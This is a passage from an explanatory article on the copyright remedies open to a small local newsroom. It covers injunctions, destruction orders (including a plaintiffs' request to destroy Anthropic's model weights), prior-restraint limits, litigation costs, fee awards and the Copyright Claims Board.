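An injunction can also cover works other than the registered ones in the lawsuit. In *Pacific and Southern Co. v. Duncan* (1984), an Atlanta television station sued a business that taped its newscasts and sold clips to the people who appeared in them. The Eleventh Circuit held that the trial judge should have granted an injunction, and that it could cover future newscasts the station had not yet registered. The station made a new newscast every day, so an injunction limited to the old one would have been almost useless. The decision would help a daily news site, though it is persuasive rather than binding in Illinois.

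A judge who finds infringement can also order the copies destroyed, which could include articles stored in a company's drafting system. The Presley plaintiffs want such an order to cover Anthropic's model weights, the internal numbers that training produces. Fox Rothschild calls that "a remarkable remedy", and a newsroom that complains about stored articles doesn't need to ask for model weights to be destroyed.

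The statute on removed credits bars injunctions that impose a prior restraint on speech or the press protected by the First Amendment. A court could probably forbid publishing The Record's photographs without their credits, but it could not require North Shore Weekly to submit its stories for approval.

### What a lawsuit costs

In the late 2010s, supporters of a small-claims system for copyright cited a survey by the American Intellectual Property Law Association that put the typical cost of a smaller federal copyright case at $278,000, nearly two-thirds of The Record's revenue for 2025. A case that settles early costs far less. A lawyer may also agree to work for a share of the award, but only if the award is likely to be substantial.

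A judge may order the losing side to pay the winner's attorney's fees. A newsroom that registered late can't recover fees for its infringement claim if it wins, but it may have to pay the defendant's fees if it loses. Judges don't award fees automatically. The rapper in *Richardson* recovered his court costs but not his attorney's fees, because the producer's claims weren't frivolous or unreasonable. Section 1202 claims have their own fee provision, which late registration doesn't affect.

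The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal that opened in 2022, is much cheaper than federal court. It hears cases online, and a newsroom doesn't need a lawyer. It can award up to $15,000 per work and $30,000 per case. Unlike a federal judge, it can award statutory damages for works registered late, up to $7,500 each and $15,000 in total. A party that brings a claim in bad faith can normally be ordered to pay at most $5,000 of the other side's costs and fees, according to the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners.

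But the Board doesn't hear claims over removed credits, and it can't order an infringer to stop unless the infringer agrees. The defendant can also refuse to take part, in which case the newsroom has to sue in federal court or drop the claim.
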